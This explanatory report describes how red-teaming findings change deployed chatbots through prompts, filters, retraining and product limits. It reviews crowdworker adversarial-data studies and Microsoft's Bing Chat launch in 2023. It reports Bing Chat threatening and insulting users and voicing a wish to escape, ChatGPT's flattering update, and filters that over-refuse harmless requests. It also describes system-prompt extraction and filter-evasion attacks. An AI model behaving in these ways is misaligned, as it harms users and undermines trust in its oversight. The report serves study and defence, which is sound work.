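# Red-teaming of deployed chatbots: how findings change prompts and training, and why the changes are hard to trace

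## What a chatbot is made of and where a failure can be fixed

A chatbot, also called a dialogue agent, is a language model that a developer has set up to converse with people, together with the instructions, filters and ordinary code around it. Two widely used chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and most of the surrounding parts control what text goes into the model and what happens to the text it produces. Chatbots can fail by inventing facts, insulting or flattering people, or helping with something dangerous. Developers search for such failures by attacking their own systems, a practice called red-teaming, and learn of others from users and journalists. Whether anyone can later show that a fix worked depends a good deal on which part of the system the developer changed.

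### The path of one reply

When a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot, software places the question in a longer text and sends that to the model. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's written instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a rough consensus that these instructions are meant to apply throughout the conversation and override any message that conflicts with them. Companies that build on someone else's model mostly keep this arrangement simple. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, found that 64% of the prompts consisted of two messages, and that 96% of those paired a fixed system message with a changing user message.

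A chatbot can have several layers of instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command with the model's developer at the top, then the organisation that deploys the model, then users. Some products let users write standing instructions, but users cannot see or change the layers above. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that the layers also accumulate, so a strange answer may come from an instruction that the person complaining has never seen.

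The earlier turns of the conversation come after the system prompt, along with any material the software has fetched, such as the shop's returns policy or a web page. *IHEval* (2025) tests whether models correctly prioritize system prompts, user instructions, conversation history and tool outputs such as this fetched material. Fetched material is a weak point because a stranger can hide an instruction in a web page to redirect the chatbot, an attack known as prompt injection.

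The model then processes the whole text using its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Each fixed set of weights is a model version, and a product name such as ChatGPT can cover many versions. The weights get their final form in post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses from humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behaviour.

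Filters, also called classifiers, check the messages going to and from the model. Anthropic runs them on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a less capable model may answer most of the requests they block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for production use, in which a lightweight probe monitors every exchange while the model is generating and a separate classifier forms the second stage. The customer sees the reply that passes the filters. Ordinary code also shapes that reply by setting how long the model reasons, how much history it receives and which tools it can call.

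### Who finds the failures

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail. The term comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to an early nineteenth-century Prussian table-top exercise in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follows it through Cold War simulations into computer security. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

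The testers may be employees or outside experts, and they may write attacks by hand, have a model generate them, or have a model expand a handwritten set. It matters as much whether they test the AI model or the AI system, which Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, define as the model plus its data inputs, software and interface. Testers who get an early model without safeguards learn about its underlying risks but not about the safety of the eventual product. Testers who get the launched product can examine what people actually use, but only after users have had access to it. OpenAI asks its testers to document each finding with the prompt, the output, a category and a risk level, and turns some findings into repeatable automated tests. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that systems change often in production, so a finding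 may no longer hold after an update.

Many findings come from people who were not looking for failures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to count the model's verbal tics. One was that it mentioned goblins increasingly often. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming tool, credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. Failures reported by users and journalists belong in the same history as those the red team finds. The practical difference is that testers usually know which version answered, while screenshots often don't show it.

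### Five places to intervene

Editing the system prompt is the quickest fix. In April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. A prompt edit affects every conversation that uses that prompt and no others. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, prompt updates for its own apps do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model.

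Within the product, though, one line can have effects its writer didn't intend. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic shipped an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its text short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran ablations on a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20. A prompt edit is easy to undo, and outsiders can trace it by reading the text if they have a copy. Anthropic publishes dated prompts, but for current models it publishes only one version, which serves some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) could compare ChatGPT's prompts from before and after the 2025 fix because someone had extracted both with an attack.

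Retraining is slower because each update needs new post-training and a round of evaluation. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in roughly its first year. A trained change affects every product that uses the new weights, and it can also spread beyond the situations it was trained for. For example, ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI found that the reward signal for it scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above comparable answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to samples with it.

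To reverse a change made by training, a developer must either restore the old weights, which discards every improvement that came with the new ones, or train again. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added a line to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress that model's references to goblins. Nobody can identify a training change by inspecting the weights. Outsiders see at most a new version name, and otherwise rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

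A filter doesn't change the model's weights and acts only on the requests or answers that trigger it, so anyone who gets past it will still encounter the original failure. Developers can add a filter faster if users won't see it. In June 2026 Anthropic had put hidden safeguards on Fable 5 that concerned the development of advanced language models, and after criticism it told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can ship quickly. The visible safeguards show users each switch to another model, which the hidden ones did not, and give API customers a reason for the refusal.

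Developers can loosen a filter as easily as they can tighten it. Tightening usually causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of production queries, a figure that counts harmless and harmful queries together.

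A developer can impose a product limit by capping the length of conversations, restricting a feature to certain customers, or removing it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and one of its models then mentioned goblins less. Limits take effect as soon as the product changes and are simple to lift. Users notice them, though they may not know why the developer imposed them. However, everyone who liked the feature loses it, and the weights stay the same, so the behavior can remain. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor.

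Changes to the surrounding code are the hardest to recognise from outside, because people blame the model. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the company's engineers, who needed over a week to confirm the cause. The repair was then straightforward, and they released it on April 10 with a version number. But the bug overlapped with another change, which lowered the default for how long the model reasons. Because the two affected different groups of users on different schedules, the result looked like a general decline.

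### Counting failures

An attack success rate is the number of attempts that produce the failure divided by the number of attempts made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reported rate depends on what is counted. Many published rates count goals instead of attempts, so a tester who tries the same request many times records a success if any try works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 392 attempts, the number used in one published study, a chatbot that fails on 1% of attempts would have a reported rate of 98%, though the same chatbot would score 1% if attempts were counted.

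A person or a program must also judge each answer. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of the acceptable answers, the measured failure rate will average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem can affect a comparison of a model before and after a fix, because a retrained model may phrase its answers differently, which can change the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. A sound comparison requires that both measured rates estimate the same quantity accurately.

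Any intervention raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can reproduce the failure, which requires the old version, the old prompt and settings, and the conversation. The second is whether the intervention removed the failure, which requires running the same test before and after with everything else unchanged. The third is what else the intervention changed, which requires tests of other behaviour. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a loop of testing, mitigation and retesting that addresses the second question. Majumdar and colleagues also want developers to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems, which is the most open-ended of the three checks and the easiest to skip.

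### An invented example: the refund promise

In this invented example, a shop's chatbot should grant refunds only within 30 days. A tester writes 20 conversations about late returns, runs each five times, and reads every answer. The chatbot promises a refund that the policy rules out in 7 of the 100 attempts, so the attack success rate is 7%. All seven failures come from three of the conversations, so a tester who counted conversations with at least one failure would report 3 in 20, or 15%. A customer who faced a 7% risk each time and asked ten times would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one false promise (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

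Team A adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to promise refunds and to point customers to the returns page. It reruns the 100 attempts that afternoon and counts 1 failure. Luck alone would produce a drop that large a few times in a hundred, so the team removes the sentence and counts 8 failures, then puts it back and counts 1. The weights, policy pages and filters stay the same throughout. Team A can therefore bring the failures back by removing the sentence, and can show that the sentence suppresses them in these conversations.

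Team A can also measure what the new sentence made worse. In 100 conversations where the customer is owed a refund, the chatbot handled 95 correctly under the old prompt and handles 80 correctly under the new one, because it now sends people to the returns page when it should just say yes. When Team A removes the sentence, the number goes back to 94. The 8 failures show that the model still has the tendency, and Team A has no evidence about conversations unlike its 20 or about the next model its supplier will release.

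Team B retrains the model. It writes correct answers to the three troublesome conversations and adds several hundred similar examples. Because a training run is expensive, the team also includes three months of help-desk transcripts and a new reward signal for brevity. Developers often ship changes together like this. Three weeks later the new version fails 0 times in 100, but it has trained on some of the test conversations, so this result can't be fairly compared with Team A's. On 100 attempts with fresh conversations, the new version fails 2 times and the old one 8.

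So Team B can show that the new version makes fewer false promises than the old one, and its fix will hold even if a colleague deletes the system prompt. But the team cannot show which part of the training caused the improvement. It may have been the refund examples, the transcripts, or the brevity signal, since a short answer has less room for a promise. To find out, the team would have to retrain the model with one of these left out, perhaps several times. Side effects are even harder to identify. The new version may be curt with people whose parcels have gone missing, and Team B will learn this only if somebody tests for it or complains. If the team has also overwritten the old weights, nobody can reproduce the original failure, and the saved transcripts are the only evidence for the 7 in 100 figure.

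A customer who tried the late-return conversations before and after either team's change would see false promises become rare. If the shop publishes its system prompt with dates, the customer can find Team A's sentence and the day it appeared. For Team B's change, the customer can find only a new version name, if the shop announces one.

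## Crowdworkers' attacks turned into training data, 2019 to 2022

Team B in the refund example trained its model on the conversations that had made it fail. This became an established method between 2019 and 2022, when several AI laboratories paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks through online platforms, to attack their systems, and then trained on the results. The researchers described their procedures in enough detail that a reader can trace an attack from the worker who wrote it to the training set, and see where it can no longer be traced.

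### Attacking a filter in rounds

In the earliest of these projects, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise offensive messages even when senders tried to get them past it. They had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after users goaded it into offensive output. They took their method from computer security, where researchers had used it to teach people to write secure programs.

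In the "build it" step, the team trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. It reached an F1 score of 83.4% on comments it had not seen. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged comments that are offensive, and recall, the share of offensive comments that the classifier flags.

In the "break it" step, crowdworkers wrote messages they considered offensive and tried to get the classifier to mark them safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn five points per session, with two tries at each, and the points had no cash value. In the "fix it" step, the team added the successful messages to the training data and trained a new classifier, which workers then attacked. From the second round on, workers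 had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one with the same message. Each of the three rounds yielded 1,000 offensive messages, which the team mixed with nine times as many harmless ones from an existing collection of small talk.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Having to fool two classifiers at once explains very little of this drop, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the latest classifier but not the original. Of the messages workers sent in the third round, the original classifier marked about 83% as safe and the latest about 19%.

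Workers used less profanity when they had to beat a classifier. Dinan and colleagues had asked other workers simply to write 3,000 offensive messages, and about 18% of those contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Attackers relied more on negation, figurative language and world knowledge, as in a message about "snakes hiding in the grass", where no single word is offensive.

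This second collection also gives the fairest measure of how much training on the attacks improved the classifier. On attacks that the team had held back from training, the classifier trained on three rounds of attacks had an F1 score of 67.6%, compared with 41.8% for one trained on the same quantity of ordinary offensive messages. The original classifier scored 0, but only because the team had selected attacks that it misclassified, so comparing its score with 67.6% overstates the improvement.

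On the Wikipedia comments, the final classifier caught slightly more offensive messages than the original (86% against 82%), but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. About 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from about 15%. This was an early form of over-refusal, and the team found it only because they kept running the old test alongside the new one.

Dinan and colleagues then changed the task by showing workers part of a conversation and asking them to continue it offensively. Three rounds of fixing had made the classifier much harder to beat with single messages, but it was still fairly easy to beat in conversation, and the workers' average score went back up to 2.89. A remark can be innocent by itself and an insult in reply to something. When one speaker says she loves to read, "reading the menu doesnt count" is a jibe that a list of bad words would miss. After training on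 2,400 of these examples, a classifier that saw the earlier conversation scored 66.4%, and one that saw only the last message scored 59.0%.

### Attacking the chatbot itself

Dinan and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the same loop could make a chatbot's own replies safer. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), at the same laboratory, Facebook AI Research, took it up in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Their workers held 14-turn conversations with a bot and tried to goad it into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, estimated how much of the population would object. Three other people later checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

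Attackers drew more unsafe replies late in a conversation than early, which Xu and colleagues attribute to workers figuring out the particular bot's weak points. Attackers also improved from one task to the next, and the workers who did well on their first task were the most likely to return. Changing the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive topics instead of swearing also helped attackers do better.

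Xu and colleagues tried two ways of using safety data. The first was a filter that considers the conversation so far. When it flags the user's message or the bot's intended reply, the system replaces the reply with a suggestion to discuss a random harmless topic. The second method trained the same behaviour into the model, so that it needed no filter. The researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the target reply, they replaced that reply with the change of subject. They preferred this method in principle, partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a filter.

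To compare the systems, the researchers had each one answer the same 180 attack conversations, which they had kept out of training, and three people judged each answer. The base model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, or weights.

| System tested by Xu and colleagues | Acceptable replies to attacks | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | not applicable |
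| With safety trained into the weights | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| With a filter trained on older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With a filter trained on older data and the new attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| With the attack-trained filter and a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The attack-trained filter cut the failure rate from 45.0% to 5.6%. It also interrupted ordinary conversations less often than one trained without the attacks, so the researchers found no measurable downside for harmless users in this case. People who compared the filtered and unfiltered bots showed no significant preference for talking at length to one over the other.

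The systems that scored 94.4% and 75.6% learned from different data, so their scores don't isolate the difference between filtering and retraining. The classifier used to retrain the chatbot had learned from Wikipedia comments and messages that Dinan and colleagues collected, not from the new attacks. Xu and colleagues make a fairer comparison between 75.6% and the 87.2% that the same classifier scored as a filter. Filtering still did better, but by about 12 points instead of 19. Nobody in this project measured the effect of training the chatbot itself on the new attacks.

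The 94.4% is also limited because, as Xu and colleagues point out, only the attack-trained classifier had been trained on data closely resembling the test. The test reused 180 conversations that workers had written against older bots, and the new systems only had to supply the next reply. Nobody tried to get past the finished system's filter. In the 2019 project, people who probed each new classifier still earned points in every round.

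### Sparrow and its rules

The Facebook workers answered one broad question about each message, whether it was acceptable. For Sparrow, a dialogue agent presented in September 2022, DeepMind split that question into separate rules written in plain language and asked people about one rule at a time. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and their judgements trained a reward model. Because the model receives the rule along with the conversation, it can score replies against any rule on the list during reinforcement learning. The advantage over a general verdict of "bad" is that people can see which rule a reply broke.

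After this training, participants could still make Sparrow break a rule 8% of the time, according to DeepMind (2022). The original dialogue model had broken rules roughly three times as often. Because these figures come from people attacking the trained agent live, they are a better guide to what a determined user would encounter than Xu's replayed conversations. They are harder to trace to a cause, though, because Sparrow also backed up factual answers with evidence from sources. Participants found 78% of those answers plausible and supported. The drop in rule-breaking therefore reflects all the differences between the two models, and a single overall percentage doesn't show which rules Sparrow followed and which it broke.

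In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving said that the long-term aim was to handle many more rules, probably with a few general ones at the top and detailed cases underneath. Zuccarelli, another commentator in the article, objected that a rule may be right in most cases but miss rarer, perhaps sensitive ones. More rules would help only if somebody thought to write the right ones, and part of the attackers' job is to show which rules are missing.

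### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) studied whether chatbots become easier or harder to attack as they get larger. Their employer, Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

At each size the team prepared four types of model. The plain language model had one sample conversation in its prompt, just enough to make it respond like a chatbot. The prompted model had fourteen, in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies to each message and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The last type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the same scoring model supplying the reward signal. RLHF takes much more computation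 in training than rejection sampling but much less for each reply.

The workers' job was to "make the AI behave badly" in a conversation, usually of one to four turns, without knowing which model they had. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances to get a bad reply and gave Anthropic a human judgement of which reply was worse. The team used these pairs to train the scoring model, called a preference model, to predict with a numerical score which replies attackers would find less harmful. The pairs came from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, so that model received 17,739 attacks, while each of the other eleven received between 1,151 and 3,081.

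So unlike Team B, the attackers never wrote a correct answer for the model to copy. They only ranked bad replies against less bad ones, and the preference model turned those rankings into the reward signal. The team also trained the preference model on separate judgements of helpfulness, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score very well.

Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. Attackers rated each of their own attempts from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored every reply in a conversation, with the lowest score used for the whole conversation. By the second measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models showed no trend with size. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model did as well as the one with rejection sampling.

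This is the study's best-remembered finding, but it needs a qualification. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Only the preference model's scores rose with size, and RLHF had trained the models to maximise those scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this training makes favourable scores likely by design. Larger models may well have learned more from the training, and the attackers' five-point scale may have been too coarse to register the difference, but the evidence for the trend comes from the same preference model that supplied the training signal.

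By both measures, rejection sampling also made the models hardest to attack overall, and the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. The researchers had the impression that the rejection sampling models often stayed harmless by being evasive. The result for the prompted models surprised the team, because the same helpful-and-harmless examples had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with fixed sets of prompts, especially in the largest models. The team suggests that fixed prompts are less hostile than a person who keeps trying.

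None of the training removed the failures. Even the safest models' scores had a long tail of harmful replies. Across all the models, attackers rated about 35% of their attempts successful. They saw two replies at every turn, so this figure doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user, who sees one.

### Whose idea of harm

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" for the workers to define, because they considered the concept complex and subjective. To check how far people agreed, they had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate how well the attack had worked. Half the transcripts came from the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and half from the RLHF model of the same size.

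Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55, the highest value they found, when they also left out the attacker. If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agree in about 78% of cases. The team calls its results "poor to fair agreement". Xu and colleagues had found something similar in their own labelling.

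Low agreement among raters limits what the training could achieve. A preference model learns a mix of its raters' opinions, and where they disagree, the mix depends on who did most of the rating. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The team reran its main comparisons between models with a statistical correction for these prolific workers and for differences in skill, and the results held. This doesn't show that a preference model trained on other people's choices would have learned the same standard.

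Pay also influenced the attacks. Workers on the main platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused one template, changing only a couple of words each time. The number of attacks therefore overstates their variety. Some kinds of failure are missing altogether. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet the team saw no attempts to get harmful code from them. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the released data doesn't include that class of attack either. For requests that called for knowledge of weapons or chemistry, the team was not sure that the workers could tell whether the model's answer was dangerous or merely wrong.

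### What others could repeat

Outsiders can inspect all this because the researchers published it. Ganguli and colleagues observe that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, since the data are offensive and can embarrass the company whose system produced them. They released theirs with documentation after filtering out text that looked like personal information, and noted that they had decided to do so largely alone because the field had no norms for it.

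Other people did use such data. *Learn What NOT to Learn*, a 2023 paper, describes experiments that used the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations to try to reduce toxic replies from a small version of BlenderBot, on a server with ordinary graphics cards. Another group used the same dataset to start off attacker models, which write attacks automatically. Outsiders can use Anthropic's data to count the types of attack again, train their own harmfulness classifiers, or check whether the successful attacks have features in common. They can't rerun the attacks on the models that originally failed, because Anthropic released the conversations without the models. Dinan and colleagues promised to release their trained classifiers and code as well as their data, so their experiment is the easiest of these to repeat from start to finish.

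None of the datasets shows which attacks changed a product that the public used. DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a research model and a proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new chatbot is more helpful, correct and harmless*. Anthropic's study also dealt with research models, some months before the company released Claude to the public. Even within the research, an individual attack is hard to trace past the preference model, because the team trained that model on comparisons from thousands of conversations together. To learn what a given group of attacks had contributed, the team would have faced Team B's problem, with both the preference model and the chatbot to retrain. The 2019 project comes closest to a record of what the attacks changed. Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier after every round, so their results show how each additional round of attacks affected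 the scores, including the scores that got worse.

### When an attack set stops being a test

An attack used in training can no longer test whether the training worked, because a chatbot that handles it well may have learned a general lesson or only that conversation. The teams therefore split what they collected. Dinan and colleagues kept a tenth of each round for the final test and another tenth for tuning. Xu and colleagues put 5,080 conversations into training and only 191 into the test portion. The model can't learn from attacks held back for testing, so teams are always under pressure to keep the test small, which makes its results less precise. With 180 conversations, sampling error alone means that the true rate behind the 94.4% could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%.

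Holding some attacks back from training solves only part of the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which a model can score better on a test than its ability justifies, and argues that a private test set prevents only the most direct one, where the test items themselves end up in the training data. In another, the test items are new but their pattern is familiar, because they come from the same source as the training examples. The paper is about tests of ability, but this description also fits Xu's held-back conversations well, because they came from the same task as the training conversations, with the same instructions and a similar crowd of workers.

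The 2019 experiment shows that a classifier's score on held-back attacks from one round can be a poor guide to how it will handle the next. After the first round of fixing, the new classifier had an F1 score of 71.8% on first-round attacks that it had not seen. Workers were then given direct access to it, and within a round they had collected 1,000 offensive messages that it marked as safe.

Angulo and colleagues propose a check for this. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that should make no difference, such as new names, altered numbers or an irrelevant clause, and then reports scores on the original and changed items side by side. A drop larger than chance would produce is evidence that the model has learned the pattern of the test, but they stress that it is not proof.

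The other remedy is to recruit new attackers, but this makes versions harder to compare. Xu and colleagues chose a fixed test because attackers differ in skill and experience, so a new group might find fewer failures only because its members were worse at the job. A fixed test allows an exact comparison but becomes less relevant over time. A developer who has kept the old version can get most of both benefits by giving it and the new version to the same new attackers at the same time. Dinan and colleagues did roughly this when they ran every message through the original classifier as well as the latest.

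Publishing an attack set also makes it less useful as a test, because other developers can train on it. Checking training data for copied text is a weak safeguard. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on reworded test questions, reached the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model, and the usual checks for overlap missed the rewording. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial chatbot's training data, and they can't establish by questioning the chatbot that it never saw a given attack set. If a chatbot does well today on the attacks Anthropic published in 2022, Angulo and colleagues would have the tester record contamination as "unknown".

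## Bing Chat in February 2023: rules and limits added after launch

Unlike the research models in the crowdworker studies, which the public never used, Bing Chat was a product. Microsoft added it to its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, and ran it on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Within ten days, users had published replies in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared love, and Microsoft had limited every conversation to five exchanges. Microsoft began loosening this product limit four days later, but it is much harder to establish whether the company also changed the model or its instructions in the same weeks.

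### Testing before launch

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, gives the fullest account of the preparation for launch. Microsoft staff began exploring GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, with no added safeguards, to see what harmful output they could produce. A second team then red-teamed the Bing product over numerous rounds. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, reports that more than 20 specialists tested the raw model and more than 50 tested the chatbot in weekly sprints with its safeguards in place. Testing the chatbot revealed new risks, which the paper does not name.

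Red-teaming finds individual cases, so Microsoft also tried to measure how common each kind of failure was. Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat, explains the method in the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*. Her team wrote templates for harmful requests and filled the blanks with different groups and prejudices. A program played the user in conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines the team had adapted from those for human experts. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who helps lead Microsoft's responsible AI work, presented the use of generative tools to identify risks as a new development, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*

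The templates Wallach describes target stereotyping and demeaning content. But in the failures that made the news, the chatbot became hostile to people who had asked it nothing prejudiced. Wallach mentions that conversations of several turns were hard to test. Microsoft's April document omits the length of the simulated conversations, which is the detail that matters most for what happened next.

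### A complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot supposedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled Bing Chat's replies in February 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, adds that another user wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and that the customer service representative did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

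Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, said in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. Matsakis reports that he later conceded the analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Gary Marcus (2023), a prominent critic of language models, raised the possibility that Microsoft had known in November and gone ahead anyway. The thread shows only that a complaint reached a Microsoft forum, and on Parakhin's account it never reached the people building the product. But the thread does weaken the company's best defence, which came from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a user had discovered this one outside the lab eleven weeks before the launch.

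It is also unclear which model that user was talking to. In 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), summarising an investigation by The Verge, reports that the first versions had much less personality. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published. The November complaint may well have concerned an early version of the model that Microsoft launched, but Microsoft's confirmation covers only the trial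 as a whole, and no public evidence ties that conversation to GPT-4.

### The leaked rules

By February 9, two days after the launch and before outsiders learned how badly the chatbot could behave, two students had each tricked it into printing its hidden system prompt. The instructions included identifying itself as Bing Search and keeping the alias "Sydney" secret. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023) lists other rules, including one to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people.

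A language model can invent plausible instructions when someone asks for them, so a single extraction is weak evidence that they are real. The Bing Chat rules are better confirmed than most leaked prompts. The second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list with a different method, according to an Ars Technica report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, then told The Verge that the rules were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls", according to BGR.

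The leak shows only what the rules were on one day. By Friday, February 10, the first student's method no longer worked. He told Ars Technica that he thought the change was small and that ways around it probably remained, but he couldn't see whether Microsoft had edited the prompt or added a filter. Two years later xAI published the prompts of its chatbot Grok, but in 2023 anyone who wanted to know how Bing's rules had changed needed a second leak. Some accounts from that spring describe a new rule against discussing life, existence or sentience, though one of the copies of the prompt they rely on came from GitHub Copilot Chat, a different Microsoft product.

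### Hostile conversations and the first limits

The hostile replies spread in the second week. One user who had asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing posted screenshots in which the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told him he had "not been a good user". When reporters from the news agency AFP asked about a story that the chatbot had claimed to spy on Microsoft employees, it called the story a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft", according to The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023). On February 16 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him.

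Microsoft had offered an explanation the evening before in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give answers outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought that copying the user's tone took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

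On Friday, February 17, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software removed the earlier exchange from the model's input. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that the chatbot also stopped discussing itself that day, a change the post did not announce. Mollman found that the chatbot now politely declined to continue when asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

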